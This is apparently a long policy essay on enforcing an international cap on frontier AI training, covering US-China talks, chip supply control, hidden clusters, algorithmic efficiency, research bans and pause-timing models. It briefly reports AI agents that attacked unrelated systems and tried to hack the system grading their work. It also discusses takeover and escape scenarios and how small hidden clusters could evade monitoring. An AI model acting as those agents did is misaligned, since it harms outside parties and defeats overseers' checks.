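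Bessent named one concrete result, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden made a similar promise that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats that earlier accord as a modest starting point for cooperation. Both promises restrict how armed forces use AI, but neither limits how strong a model may become. Bessent also said that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the new promise.

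Sceptics doubt that China would keep a stricter promise. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, whose author used to lead the State Department's work on arms control with Russia, argues that the Chinese government has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. This is a serious warning against relying on trust. The MIRI agreement would rely on inspectors instead, but nobody can know whether China would let them in until it receives a real offer.

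### What a coalition would offer and threaten

Scher and colleagues accept most of the objection. They write that a halt must cover every country, because otherwise the less cautious would continue. They propose reaching full coverage in steps.

The United States and China would first agree with each other. The agreement would then include each country's nearest rival and put the two strongest states on the same side, so neither would protect a country that stayed out. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the organisation AI Safety Connect, also thinks everything depends on these two countries. In *If AI Has a 20% Chance of Destroying Humanity, What Should We Do?* (Zhang, 2026), an interview in the Chinese press, he says that if a single party refuses all limits, the others have little reason to slow down alone. He also sees a practical basis for a deal, because Chinese models are popular around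 the world and American chips are important in China.

The coalition would then invite everyone else to join. Members could receive security and access to computing infrastructure for permitted uses. This might be a good bargain for most countries. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries hold 87% of large AI models and 91% of the industry's venture capital. A country that was never going to train a frontier model gives up very little by promising not to, and gains the use of chips it could not otherwise afford.

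The offer has weaknesses. Miailhe says many poorer countries fear depending on foreign AI, and some African states feel pressure to join the AI race while they are still building power grids and networks. That fear of dependence would grow if two great powers decided who may use computing power. Access to AI models would be a poor reward, since anyone can already download Kimi K3 for free. The coalition would have to offer chips, electricity and a share in decisions. The MIRI text would let the ruling council add other powerful states, but says a small council is preferable because it can act quickly.

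The coalition would use export controls to stop sales of AI chips, and of the equipment and materials needed to make them, to countries that still refused. It would also apply the usual international pressure, such as sanctions and visa bans. If someone kept trying to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt the project.

None of this explains how to get China to join. Goldstein and Salib argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should offer a mutual one and be ready to throttle trade if China refuses. China would then risk losing trade if it stayed out, and would give up less by joining than under a deal that kept it behind.

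The threat of trade pressure is the weaker half of this proposal because China can restrict trade as well, and it dominates the processing of rare earths, the metals in many magnets and electronic parts. In 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs against each other until both had reason to want a truce. In June 2026 Bessent warned that the United States would retaliate against anyone who tried to "weaponise supply chains", which is much the same tactic as the one proposed here. Trade pressure might also confirm the Chinese suspicion that slowing AI is a form of containment. It would probably work best as a penalty for breaking an agreement that China already considered fair.

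### Who controls the chips

The argument that a cap could be enforced globally depends mostly on control of the chip supply. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print their finest circuits. A country without access to these suppliers would need many years to build its own chip industry. If the United States, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands all enforced a cap, an outsider would have only the chips it already owned and any it could smuggle in.

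China is the only country that might escape this control. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own full set of chips and software, and that the most advanced Nvidia chip it could buy was the second-tier H200. He has an interest in making American policy look successful, but if he is right, China is only months behind in models but years behind in the hardware needed to train them.

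How long China stays behind depends partly on what the United States sells. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* notes that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still use H200s, and that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million of them. An H200 performs as many operations a second as an H100. Two million H200s running at half speed could in principle complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about twelve days. By November 2026 Bessent was reporting few Chinese orders, which he attributed to China's wish to build its own chips. That month's restrictions also cover overseas data centres where Chinese firms could rent computing power, which closes one route a firm might use to escape a cap.

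AI Frontiers suggests selling China chips only somewhat better than those it can make itself, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in computing power. The policy might slow China's chip industry by giving its customers a better alternative. It would also keep China in second place, which Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse.

China was trying to build its own chip supply before the American controls began, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Chinese government has signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei's chips and buy foreign ones only to fill gaps. China is therefore unlikely to depend on foreign chips for ever, whether the United States sells to it generously or controls sales strictly. Once China can make enough good chips, it could also supply others outside the agreement, and American control of the supply would no longer be enough to enforce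 a cap.

If China joined early, its chip industry would strengthen the agreement, because inspections would then cover both sources of supply. Scher and colleagues also warn that the later an agreement comes, the more AI hardware will have spread and the weaker the bottlenecks in the supply chain will be.

### Why a country that is behind might join

A country that is losing a race has a good reason to want it stopped. A small model shows when this reason is strong enough. Let winning the race be worth 1 to a state, coming second be worth s, a joint halt be worth h, and a takeover be worth nothing. If p is the chance that the race ends in a takeover and q is the state's chance of winning if it does not, the state does better in a joint halt when

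h > (1 − p) × (q + (1 − q) × s)

The table uses made-up values, with s at 0.4 and h at 0.7 except where it gives another number.

| The state's position | Chance of winning, q | Halting is better if the takeover risk is |
|---|---|---|
| Well ahead | 90% | above 26% |
| Somewhat ahead | 70% | above 15% |
| Behind | 30% | anything, even zero |
| Behind, and a halt would lock in second place (h = 0.5) | 30% | above 14% |
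| Able to cheat while the others halt | 95% | above 28% |

The leader is the hardest to persuade. Trump's claim to be "leading by a lot" implies a high q, which is an argument against a joint halt for anyone who thinks the risk of takeover is small. Bessent's remark is a reason never to halt alone, but it also supports a joint halt. If nothing else matters once China is ahead, coming second is worth nothing, and s is zero. A state with a 70% chance of winning should then accept a joint halt however small the risk of takeover, because racing means a 30% chance of losing everything.

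Whether the country behind would join depends largely on whether the terms would keep it behind. A deal that let both sides advance at the same slower pace would preserve the American lead. A low cap would apply equally to both sides' new models, and China would hold the same veto as the United States. But each side would keep its existing models, so the United States would still have better models and more chips to run them on. China might reasonably ask for access to American models or chips in return for joining, or refuse to sign until it had caught up.

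Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its lead under their agreement, and this makes the agreement easier for China to accept but harder for the United States. Goldstein and Salib's point about second place therefore supports a strict and equal cap over a gentler slowdown, but it does not overcome Trump's reluctance.

The last row of the table shows why promises are not enough. If both countries put the risk of takeover at 20%, each would prefer a joint halt to a race, but would like it even better if only the other side halted. Halting is worth 0.7 to a state, while secretly carrying on is worth almost 0.78. If inspectors had a 50% chance of catching a cheat, the penalty would have to equal about 15% of the value of winning to deter cheating. Sanctions could plausibly be that severe for a country that depends on trade, but they might not be for one that expected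 to control the world's most powerful technology within a year.

These results depend on what governments believe about the risk. Officials who put it at 1% would see a halt as a pure loss whenever their country was ahead. The *Qiushi* essay therefore matters more than its vague proposals suggest, because a Chinese government that took the threat to human survival seriously would have a reason to join whatever the Americans offered. Trump's talk of hoaxes is a bigger obstacle for the same reason.

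### When enforcement could lead to war

Sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and has continued its programme under heavy sanctions. AI development is easier to obstruct in one respect, because it needs thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers and need replacing. But a government that believed AI would guarantee its survival might accept the same hardship North Korea has.

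The remaining option is to disrupt the project by a cyberattack, sabotage or bombing a data centre, for example. Israel destroyed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 without starting a wider war, which is some evidence that a limited strike can stay limited. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea have them, and any of these states might refuse to join. The coalition would probably go no further than sanctions and covert sabotage against them, even though their refusal would be the most dangerous.

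Suppose that a takeover would kill all eight billion people and that a nuclear war would kill two billion. A strike that lowered the chance of takeover by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. Counting lives alone, it would be justified only if the chance that it led to such a war were below 4%. Nobody could estimate either the reduction in takeover risk or the chance of war with confidence in a crisis, and a government that doubted the danger of AI would see the strike only as an act of aggression.

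Defenders of a cap can answer that a race also risks war. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a policy paper by former Google head Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks, warns that an American attempt to gain exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke fierce retaliation from China, perhaps by cyberattack. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* quotes their reasoning that rivals would not "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide". The three expect states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any such project, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz goes further and says he thinks a country about to face a rival's superintelligence might consider outright war, because it could be too late if it waited.

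If they are right, an open race and a cap both carry a risk of violence. In an open race, the country that fell behind would have a strong motive to attack before the leader finished. If the United States and China had both signed an agreement, the likely targets would be a few smaller projects, and neither country would need to fear that the other was about to win. That would probably make a war between them less likely but raise the risk of a clash with a third country.

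This advantage disappears unless both great powers join. If the United States adopted a cap alone and then threatened to destroy Chinese data centres, it would face all the dangers of a confrontation between nuclear powers, with no inspectors to determine whether a suspicious building was really a threat. Even a united coalition would have to find a forbidden project before threatening it, which would be much harder if the builders needed few chips and could hide them.

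## Could the danger point be reached with little or hidden computing power?

A forbidden project would be harder to find if it needed fewer chips. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about twelve days on 100,000 H100 chips, and a run of 10^24 FLOP would take just as long on 1,000. The larger site would draw at least 70 megawatts through power lines visible in satellite images, while the smaller one would draw less than one megawatt, as many factories do. Inspectors would therefore have to look for much smaller sites under a low cap than under a high one.

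### Finding hidden chips

Scher and colleagues set target dates by which authorities should be monitoring every cluster of a given size. The run times in the table apply if the chips use a low-precision number format and work at half their top speed in it.

| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target date for monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | day 1 |
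| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | never |

The targets look optimistic. Elsewhere in the same text, Scher and colleagues write that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, that they are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Satellite images and electricity records mainly help find the largest sites. To find small ones, authorities would depend on sales records, interviews and tip-offs. Smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

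A cluster at MIRI's 16-chip limit would need about 730 days to reach the cap. MIRI admits that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters this small, but hopes that such an unusually long run would expose the builders. If authorities had a 5% chance each month of noticing a secret run, they would have about a 71% chance of catching it over two years. Their chance of catching a 117-day run on 100 chips would be only 18%, unless the larger cluster was easier to spot.

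Under a cap of 10^26, a cluster would need about 1,600 chips to reach the limit in two years, so inspectors could ignore anything much smaller. Such a cap would be far easier to enforce, but it would protect people only if models trained with a hundred times as much computation were still safe.

### How quickly the need for chips falls

Better methods reduce the number of chips a builder needs. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. That would move it from the top of MIRI's permitted range to a level that needs no approval, and 16 chips could do that much training in a week. Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that a model that needed 10,000 H100s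 in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho raises his best guess to tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives two- to sixfold, but relies on a 2024 study.

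The highest figures come from Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI agreement, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of performance on a set of ten benchmarks, he found the least computation any model had used to reach it, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and his weighted average was about 60-fold. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, used about a tenth of the training FLOP of the company's Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it seven and a half months later.

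Scher's results for single levels ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, so a commenter on LessWrong called the method unreliable. The same commenter still predicted a fall of about thirteenfold over the following year. Scher's own overall guess is twentyfold.

At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds a rate of only about 1.6-fold a year when model size and the amount of data stay fixed.

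| Estimate | Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | 9.8 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2 years |
| Scher, overall guess | 20-fold | 18 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 13 months |

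### Which rate applies under a cap

Scher's figures measure how fast developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached, which is easier than reaching a new one. A small model can learn from the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the computation. Under a cap, developers could still learn from existing models, but no stronger ones would appear. The catch-up rate is therefore the right one to use if an existing model is already close to the danger point, but it overstates how soon a small training run could reach a danger point well beyond every existing model.

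A cap might also slow improvements in AI methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from a few inventions that bring larger gains as training runs grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that past gains would have been much smaller without growth in FLOP.

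This supports a cap, but the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the cap, and the researchers extrapolated from there. Ho also points out that models improved in the year before he wrote even though training computation grew little, and he thinks better data is the easier explanation. A cap on FLOP would not stop people from improving their data.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) suggests how both findings could be true. Over the period it covers, growth in computation drove most of the progress at the frontier, while shared improvements in methods contributed only a factor of 7.5. But the computation needed for modest capabilities fell by as much as 8,000-fold. A cap would probably delay new capabilities for longer than it would keep old ones from becoming achievable with little computation.

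### Why proponents would restrict research

Even at the slowest of these rates, a fixed cap would protect people less each year. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model matched earlier performance with fewer FLOP. Inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. If training efficiency tripled each year, the smallest cluster worth monitoring would shrink from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years, and after that the coalition would have to monitor people's home computers. Scher and colleagues are not sure anyone could do this, and they consider it morally undesirable.

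They would restrict research instead, partly because steady progress reduces the computation needed. The transformer alone cut it by about a factor of seven, equal to two years of ordinary progress, and another invention like it could come with little warning. Somebody might also find an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips. In *The Closing Window* (2026), the MIRI researcher Peter Barnett likewise thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. He is not the Matthew Barnett who opposes a pause.

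The MIRI agreement would ban research on general training methods, more efficient chips, and training across scattered sites. Members could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations.

A ban on AI research would harm open science most directly. A researcher who posted a paper on faster training, or a lecturer who explained it to students, could be committing an offence. The closest precedent is an American law of 1946 that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it. Nobody knows whether that law violates the constitutional right to free speech. The government went to court in 1979 to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme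 Court could rule. A ban on AI research would affect many more people than a ban on bomb designs.

It would also have to be enforced against individuals. Scher and colleagues write that penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Someone could discover a forbidden method by accident, so the agreement would create a secure channel for reporting it.

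Useful methods would disappear along with dangerous ones, and not only in biology. The two would be hard to separate even in safety research. Training models on human ratings began partly as a way to make AI safer, and it then made chatbots far more useful.

The main reply to these worries is that few people would come under close scrutiny. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that probably a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Governments could offer many of these people other work, as an international centre did for Soviet weapons scientists from 1994.

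This is a good answer where a project needs a large team of experts. It is weaker for a new idea that a few people could develop, because millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Chip inspections would not catch such a small group either. The largest experiments in Gundlach's study of the transformer needed only 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in seventeen minutes. But ideas that work in small tests often fail in large models, and the cap would prevent anyone from legally testing them at full scale. This would make secret research less useful, and the research ban would in turn keep the cap from becoming obsolete.

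### When AI systems do the research

Limits on human researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the work themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could then keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In the model, this requires both the share of research tasks AI can do and the amount of work it gets out of each chip to grow fast enough. If AI can do only some of the tasks, progress is limited by how fast people can do the rest. If it can do nearly all of them but gets little work out of each chip, there is too little AI labour to do them.

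Tadepalli estimates how many times the share of tasks and the work per chip each double when total research effort doubles. Progress keeps accelerating only if both numbers are above one. The estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for work per chip, which is barely above the threshold. Across many simulations with different assumptions, progress accelerated in 49%. That share was 85% among the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency gains and zero among the fifth with the slowest.

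The model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for training and experiments, which a cap would limit. Ho thinks this bottleneck makes runaway progress less likely, but he still gives about a 15% chance that automated research would bring a 100,000-fold improvement in one year. If he is roughly right, a cap could fail within months of the first system able to automate AI research.

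To prevent this, inspectors would have to check what existing models were working on as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues concede that this is much harder. Their rules assume that existing models can do little of this research, but developers now report that AI is speeding up their work.

### Models that anyone can download

A builder could also start from one of the Chinese models that anyone can download. The parameters of the largest take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A model that took 10,000 chips to train can run on a few. Sixteen chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training in about ten weeks, so authorities would have far less time to notice a violation than if the builder trained a new model.

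Nobody knows how much more capable a released model could become with further training. Epoch AI cites rough estimates that single improvements in post-training have usually helped as much as multiplying training computation by 5 to 30. For the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, the gain on some tests was equivalent to about ten times the training computation. Although the models released so far have not proved catastrophically dangerous, another technique this effective might bring one of them close to the danger point without anyone exceeding the cap on new training runs.

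Peter Barnett argues that if a company published a model that was already dangerous, stopping people from running it could become practically impossible. Keeping the model private would not fully solve the problem, because nobody can yet prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. This supports MIRI's view that a cap has to come before dangerous models exist. It is also a reason for governments to restrict the release of the strongest models now, without waiting for a treaty.

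### Secret state projects

A government could build a larger secret project than almost any private group could. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, thirty times the cap. One with 10,000 could perform 3 × 10^26, more than half the estimated total used to train Grok 4. Scher and colleagues think that large secret AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but that governments may build them once they understand what is at stake.

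If a member of the agreement suspected another of cheating, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection, so either could block a search of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI based the procedure, is stricter because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. A veto by either country would at least warn the other, which would still have its satellites and spies.

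Military sites are particularly difficult because if a country refuses to open its military data centres or classified research programmes, its rivals may suspect it of breaking the agreement even when it is hiding nothing. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite their deep distrust. But inspectors could check those limits by counting missiles, a method that doesn't work for research ideas.

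A secret project also needs people. Peter Barnett thinks that a government would find it hard to recruit top AI researchers without anyone noticing, and the MIRI agreement would offer asylum to those who reported a violation. Recruitment and whistleblowers would probably expose a project on the scale of a leading AI company. Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of researchers pursuing a different approach on common hardware would be much harder to detect.

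### Breakout time

If a government left the agreement openly, its breakout time, meaning the time it would need to build a dangerous system, would depend heavily on the chips it had kept. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about four months. With a million, it would need twelve days. Reconnecting the chips and preparing the data would add to these times, but better methods would shorten them. If the coalition had destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, the government might need a decade or more, according to Scher and colleagues.

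They decided to keep the chips anyway, for the sake of today's AI services. This choice connects the two main objections to a cap. Supporters can say that people would keep the benefits of existing models, but only because the chips would stay in place, and those chips would let a state that left the agreement catch up quickly.

The agreement would require a country that wanted to leave to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, but a government determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. North Korea withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty before its first nuclear test.

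The coalition could lengthen the breakout time without destroying every chip. It could limit production, keep large clusters in third countries that could seize them, or install switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's chips. Scher and colleagues mention all three, but their draft requires none of them. Controls on current chips are too weak to rely on against a hostile government, and Scher and colleagues expect better ones to take two to five years to develop.

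### How long a cap could hold

Let D be the danger point, measured in the FLOP it would take with today's methods, and let C be the cap. If the FLOP needed fall by a factor of a each year, a run at the cap becomes dangerous after T years, where

T = log(D / C) / log(a)

The table uses 10^28 FLOP as the danger point, about twenty times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. This figure is only illustrative, since nobody knows the true one. The lowest rate, 1.2-fold a year, represents a research ban that works very well.

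| Yearly fall in FLOP needed | Legal run, cap of 10^24 | Legal run, cap of 10^26 | Hidden run, 1,000 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 51 years | 25 years | 32 years |
| 1.6-fold | 20 years | 10 years | 12 years |
| 3-fold | 8 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| 10-fold | 4 years | 2 years | 2.5 years |
| 20-fold | 3 years | 18 months | 23 months |

Without limits on research, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would therefore prevent developers from reaching the danger point for roughly three to eight years, or less if a government had a secret cluster. Peter Barnett's figure of a "few months" would be right only if the danger point were very close to the cap, or if AI systems took over the research. If the danger point were 10^30 FLOP, the low cap would work for 50% longer.

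Research limits could make the cap last for decades, but only if they stopped nearly all progress. If methods still improved threefold a year under a ban, the cap could fail in about eight years. Sudden inventions would also matter more when progress is slow. At 1.2-fold a year, a single advance as large as the transformer would use up almost eleven of the 51 years the cap would otherwise last. No government has ever tried to halt a civilian field of this size, so there is no good evidence about which row of the table a real ban would match.

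The decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind depends on strictly limiting research and keeping AI systems from doing it. A cap alone might delay the danger point by several years, which is less than the wait of nine to twenty years that Bostrom's method gives when the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year.

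## Would stopping early waste time that is worth more later?

If a cap can hold for only a few years, its timing matters. Some people who want to slow AI down oppose a low cap because they think safety researchers learn most from the strongest models. If they are right, researchers would learn as much from one year studying a system close to superintelligence as from several years with weaker ones. A halt that starts now would then use up time and political support that could do more good later.

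### Amodei's plan for pacing

Amodei thinks campaigners' calls for a pause on AI in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He writes that studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He finds the models of 2026 far more informative, and argues that an extra year or two before AI systems reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making these systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

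Two developments persuaded Amodei that the industry should slow down. The first is that AI progress has sped up sharply since about the summer of 2026, because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

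His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. They check safety practices, report incidents and help to assess both finished models and the training process. Anthropic has committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so it would need government support.
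3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Unlike a training cap, pacing would let developers keep training larger models, as long as they took enough time to make each one safe and outside evaluators confirmed it.

Amodei's argument is stronger against a cap in 2023 than against a cap now. The MIRI agreement would leave existing models in use, so researchers could keep studying the models that he calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Which models they could study would depend on when the cap began, not on how low it was. They would not have the stronger models that would have come later, either to study or to use as research assistants. They could run only modest training experiments, and the agreement's research ban might forbid some useful safety methods.

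The argument for waiting for a better model to study also has no obvious stopping point. In 2029 someone could say that the models of 2026 were primitive by comparison and that the really informative ones were a year away. Waiting makes sense only while the next model is safe to build, and nobody knows how long that will be.

### The open letter and four ways to slow down

The word "pacing" spread through an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of the leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 a day later. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing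 down automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a rough count in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The signatories want different things. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that countries might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who writes as viemccoy opposes stopping. The letter is therefore good evidence that employees are worried, but not that they prefer pacing to a cap.

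Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but too soft. It asks for time to "develop security measures" and "strengthen oversight", and he thinks neither would do much against a self-improving superintelligence. If he is right, slowing down helps only when it leads to a real solution or to a decision not to build such a system.

A week after the letter, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* described four ways the American government could slow its own companies.

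| Option | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving customers | Companies could stockpile data to train on later |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | It slows progress most when models are still fairly weak |
| Delay on research models | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Auditors must recognise AI research when they see it |
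| Risk ceiling | At most a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month | Assessors must estimate the risk, and companies will press them for low figures |

The group thinks a well-run risk ceiling would be best because it would slow companies most when the danger was greatest. Late in the process, moving too fast is riskier, and stronger AI systems can help more with safety. The same reasoning counts against a low cap.

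The group is confident that governments should slow development sharply once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members disagree about whether to slow sharply before that milestone, and their median forecasts for it range from 2027 to 2030. They also see a danger in waiting, because a government might change its mind, or AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that it had reached this one.

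### Bostrom's late and short pause

In the life-expectancy model described earlier, safety improves at the same rate every year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* adds a version in which the rate changes. Before an advanced system exists, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system, they can test it directly and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress then slows because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

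The table uses Bostrom's stages with made-up rates of progress.

| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | depends on the technology | 10% |
| First study of the system | 6 months | 70% |
| Continued fast progress | 1 year | 40% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 10% |
| Fundamental research | no limit | 2% |

If p0 is the starting risk, r1, r2 and so on are the continuous rates of progress in each stage, and t1, t2 and so on are the years spent in each, the risk at launch is

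p0 × e^(−(r1 t1 + r2 t2 + …))

Suppose the risk is 50% when the system first exists, 27% after six months of study, and 16% after another year, and then falls by only 10% a year. In Bostrom's basic model, waiting for a 10% yearly reduction is worthwhile only while the risk is above about 19%, so the best pause lasts 18 months. If the risk had fallen by 10% a year from the start, the best pause would have lasted 9.4 years.

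Those 18 months cut the risk by two-thirds. Researchers without access to the system, cutting the remaining risk by 10% a year, would need about ten and a half years to achieve the same reduction. If access to the advanced system does speed up their work by about this much, halting long before that system exists is a very slow way to reduce risk.

Bostrom's own results have the same pattern. When the windfall is large, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. If people can also choose how quickly to reach the advanced system, hurrying is often best. In one case, developers would have needed five years to build the system at their usual speed, and the best plan was to build it, pause and launch it within 1.3 years.

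He adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. A system with a 50% risk fails half the time, so repeated failures are a sign of serious danger. The best policy is then to launch or wait depending on the results, which usually means launching within a year or two unless the system started out very dangerous. This is better than a fixed date, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

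All of this depends on a windfall that nobody has measured. The short pause also depends on the model's unrealistically high death rate. With the actual rate, the best pause in the example is six and a half years.

An early halt does not rule out a later pause. Suppose developers could build the advanced system now, but governments first imposed a ten-year halt, during which safety research cut the risk by 10% a year. The 18-month pause after the halt would bring the risk down to about 6% instead of 16%. At the actual death rate, about 8% of today's population would die during those ten years, slightly less than the ten-point fall in risk. On these numbers, a person alive today would have a slightly better chance of surviving with both the halt and the pause than with the pause alone.

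Bostrom warns that if governments pause AI development too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. This is a serious risk for a low cap, because its benefits would be invisible if it worked. But if people wait for the ideal moment, governments may still not act in time.

### If studying the system is dangerous

In Bostrom's model, AI can destroy humanity only when someone launches the system. He also considers a scenario in which the world becomes more dangerous once advanced systems exist, for instance because they help people make biological weapons. In that scenario, doubling the death rate during the pause modestly shortens the best pause. But the scenario doesn't cover the possibility that a system escapes and takes over while researchers are still studying it.

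The agents in the Hugging Face incident were far from taking over the world, but they did attack outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. A more capable system might do the same before its developers understood it. In that case, researchers would have to reduce some of the risk before they had the system to study.

The next table shows the average chance that a person alive today survives both the wait and the launch. It uses the rates above, with an 18-month pause at the end in every case. It leaves out ordinary deaths during the pause because they are the same in every case. In the second row, studying the system carries a 20% chance of takeover, which earlier safety research reduces at the same rate as the launch risk.

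| | No early halt | Ten-year halt first, actual death rate | Ten-year halt first, Bostrom's death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the system is safe | 84% | 87% | 73% |
| Studying it carries a 20% risk | 67% | 81% | 68% |

If studying the system is dangerous, the early halt becomes much more attractive. At the actual death rate, its advantage grows from 3 percentage points to 14. This still depends on safety research making good progress on weaker models. If risk fell by only 1% a year during the early halt, the survival chance in the second row would be about 65%, slightly lower than with no early halt.

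### What builds up during a halt

While a halt stops training runs, factories may still produce more and better chips, researchers may find better methods, and companies may collect more data. When the halt ends, developers could use all of this at once to make AI stronger. This build-up is called a compute overhang, although it can include methods as well as computing power.

The jump in AI capability when a halt ends could be very large. If computing power doubled every six months and methods improved threefold a year during a halt, after five years a developer could restart with about a thousand times as much computing power, and each operation would do the work of about 240 today. AI might then jump past several levels of capability in a single step, and Bostrom points out that people would have had no chance to learn from the weaker systems in between. In his most extreme case, the halt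 lasts until ordinary consumer hardware can run a superintelligence, and governments can no longer control it.

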